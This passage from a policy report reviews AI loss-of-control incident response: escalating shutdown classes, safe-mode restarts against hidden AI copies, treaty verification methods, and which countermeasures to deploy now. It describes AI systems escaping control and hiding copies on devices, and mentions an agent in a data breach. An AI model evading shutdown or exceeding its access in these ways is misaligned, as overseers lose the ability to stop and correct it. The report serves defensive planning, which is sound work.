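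*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with catastrophes, in which people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. It divides the recoverable ones into accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt a falling stock market, suit this case because the danger ends once the systems stop interacting. In an adversarial incident, an AI is trying to escape control. Officials then escalate their response step by step and keep each restriction in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

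He sorts the restrictions into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, Class 1 can shut down cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 shuts down infrastructure such as power. Officials should move up a class only when the incident is doing about as much harm as the shutdown would. Copies of the AI hidden on ordinary devices could restart once the network returns, so machines should come back in a safe mode while investigators check them.

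The paper is conceptual and uses no incident data. It also leaves out detection, a serious gap because officials have to know which kind of incident they face before they can choose a response. The agent in the Medicare breach did far too little harm to fall under this framework, but it would have been hard to classify because it was looking for a statistic and was neither resisting its operators nor involved with other agents.

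Gruetzemacher makes a good case that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if society can get through it. A water utility that staff can run by hand is better protected against hackers, and manual operation also makes a deliberate network shutdown less harmful. The second benefit strengthens the case for drills, though nobody can say by how much.

### Verification before a treaty

Governments may one day agree to limit the most dangerous AI research, and each will want to check that the others comply. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide are working on technology for checking compliance. At $250,000 each, they cost about $12.5 million a year.

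One method is the spot check, in which a country declares what its data centre has computed and an inspector reruns random pieces and compares the results. If 5% of the pieces hide forbidden work, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Other methods use chips that securely report what code they are running, or power meters that suggest what kind of work a data centre is doing. None of these methods is mature, and all of them would miss undeclared data centres. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for those using satellite images and records of chip sales.

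Fist and colleagues cite as a precedent Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests. It began in 1959, and its first satellites were launched in October 1963, about a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. A treaty may be able to cover more if verification technology is ready early.

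One proposal is for a consortium, led jointly by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry, to build prototypes. In one of its competitions, teams would make mock agreements about small computer clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. This would test readiness during development. The consortium would also coordinate a pilot data centre with all the parts working together. A rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

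It makes sense to stop at the pilot. Suppose reaching that stage costs $100 million and keeping the technology current costs $30 million a year, because each generation of chips needs new work and people get better at cheating. Suppose also that the technology has a 50% chance of working and would bring an agreement into force two years sooner. If governments have a 10% chance each year of wanting such an agreement, then by the earlier formula for comparing shelving with waiting, the reserve is worthwhile if each month's delay would cost more than $37.5 million. At a 1% chance, the threshold is $300 million a month. Both thresholds are low for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, but the 50% is a guess about technology that hardly exists.

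Getting other countries to trust the equipment is harder than funding it. China has little reason to accept equipment that an American consortium designed alone, so foreign teams should attack the prototypes before anyone relies on them. Fist and colleagues propose opening the competition to other countries' AI institutes.

### What to deploy now

A digital countermeasure should already be in use if it is cheap, if people would benefit from it every day, or if nobody could install it during a crisis.

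| Countermeasure | Stopping point | Yearly upkeep | Activation time | Main cause of decay | Now or reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch channel | In routine use, emergency rules agreed | Little beyond ordinary updates | Hours | Unregistered machines | Now |
| Recovery images | Offline, with monthly trials | $12,000 per organisation | Hours to days | Missing security fixes | Reserve |
| Manual operation | Written down and drilled | $30,000 for 40,000 people, with offline copies | 3 hours | New staff and equipment | Reserve |
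| Strong models for finding flaws | In use on critical software | Model access, plus people to fix the flaws | Weeks to fix what they find | Attackers catch up in about 8 months | Now |
| Call-backs and signed videos | In daily use | $21,000 per company for call-backs | None | Old numbers, stolen keys | Now |
| Public alerts | Texts approved, channel tested | $21,000 | Minutes | Staff and channels change | Reserve |
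| Contact desk, expiring keys and logs | In daily use | $1.25 million for a shared desk, $4,400 for logs | Minutes | Keys and systems nobody listed | Now |
| Cloud suspension | Agreement signed and drilled | Drills and legal review | Under an hour, if drilled | New providers | Reserve |
| Verification technology | Pilot data centre | $30 million | Months after an agreement | New chips, new ways to cheat | Reserve, except chip features |

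The activation times for agents and alerts are targets, since no government has published a full trial of either.

Logging and video signing have to be in use before an emergency, because nobody can create last month's records once it starts, and the public won't have time to get used to checking signatures. Verification features that must be built into chips also have to come early, since data centres may keep the chips they buy today for years. Manual operation, cloud suspension and public alerts do harm or lose their effect when used unnecessarily, so people have to practise them in drills instead of using them daily.

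Some measures may move from one group to the other. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of business, each costing millions to billions of dollars. If he is right, companies will suspend agents and restore backups every month, and this regular use will keep those measures working without a separate budget for drills.
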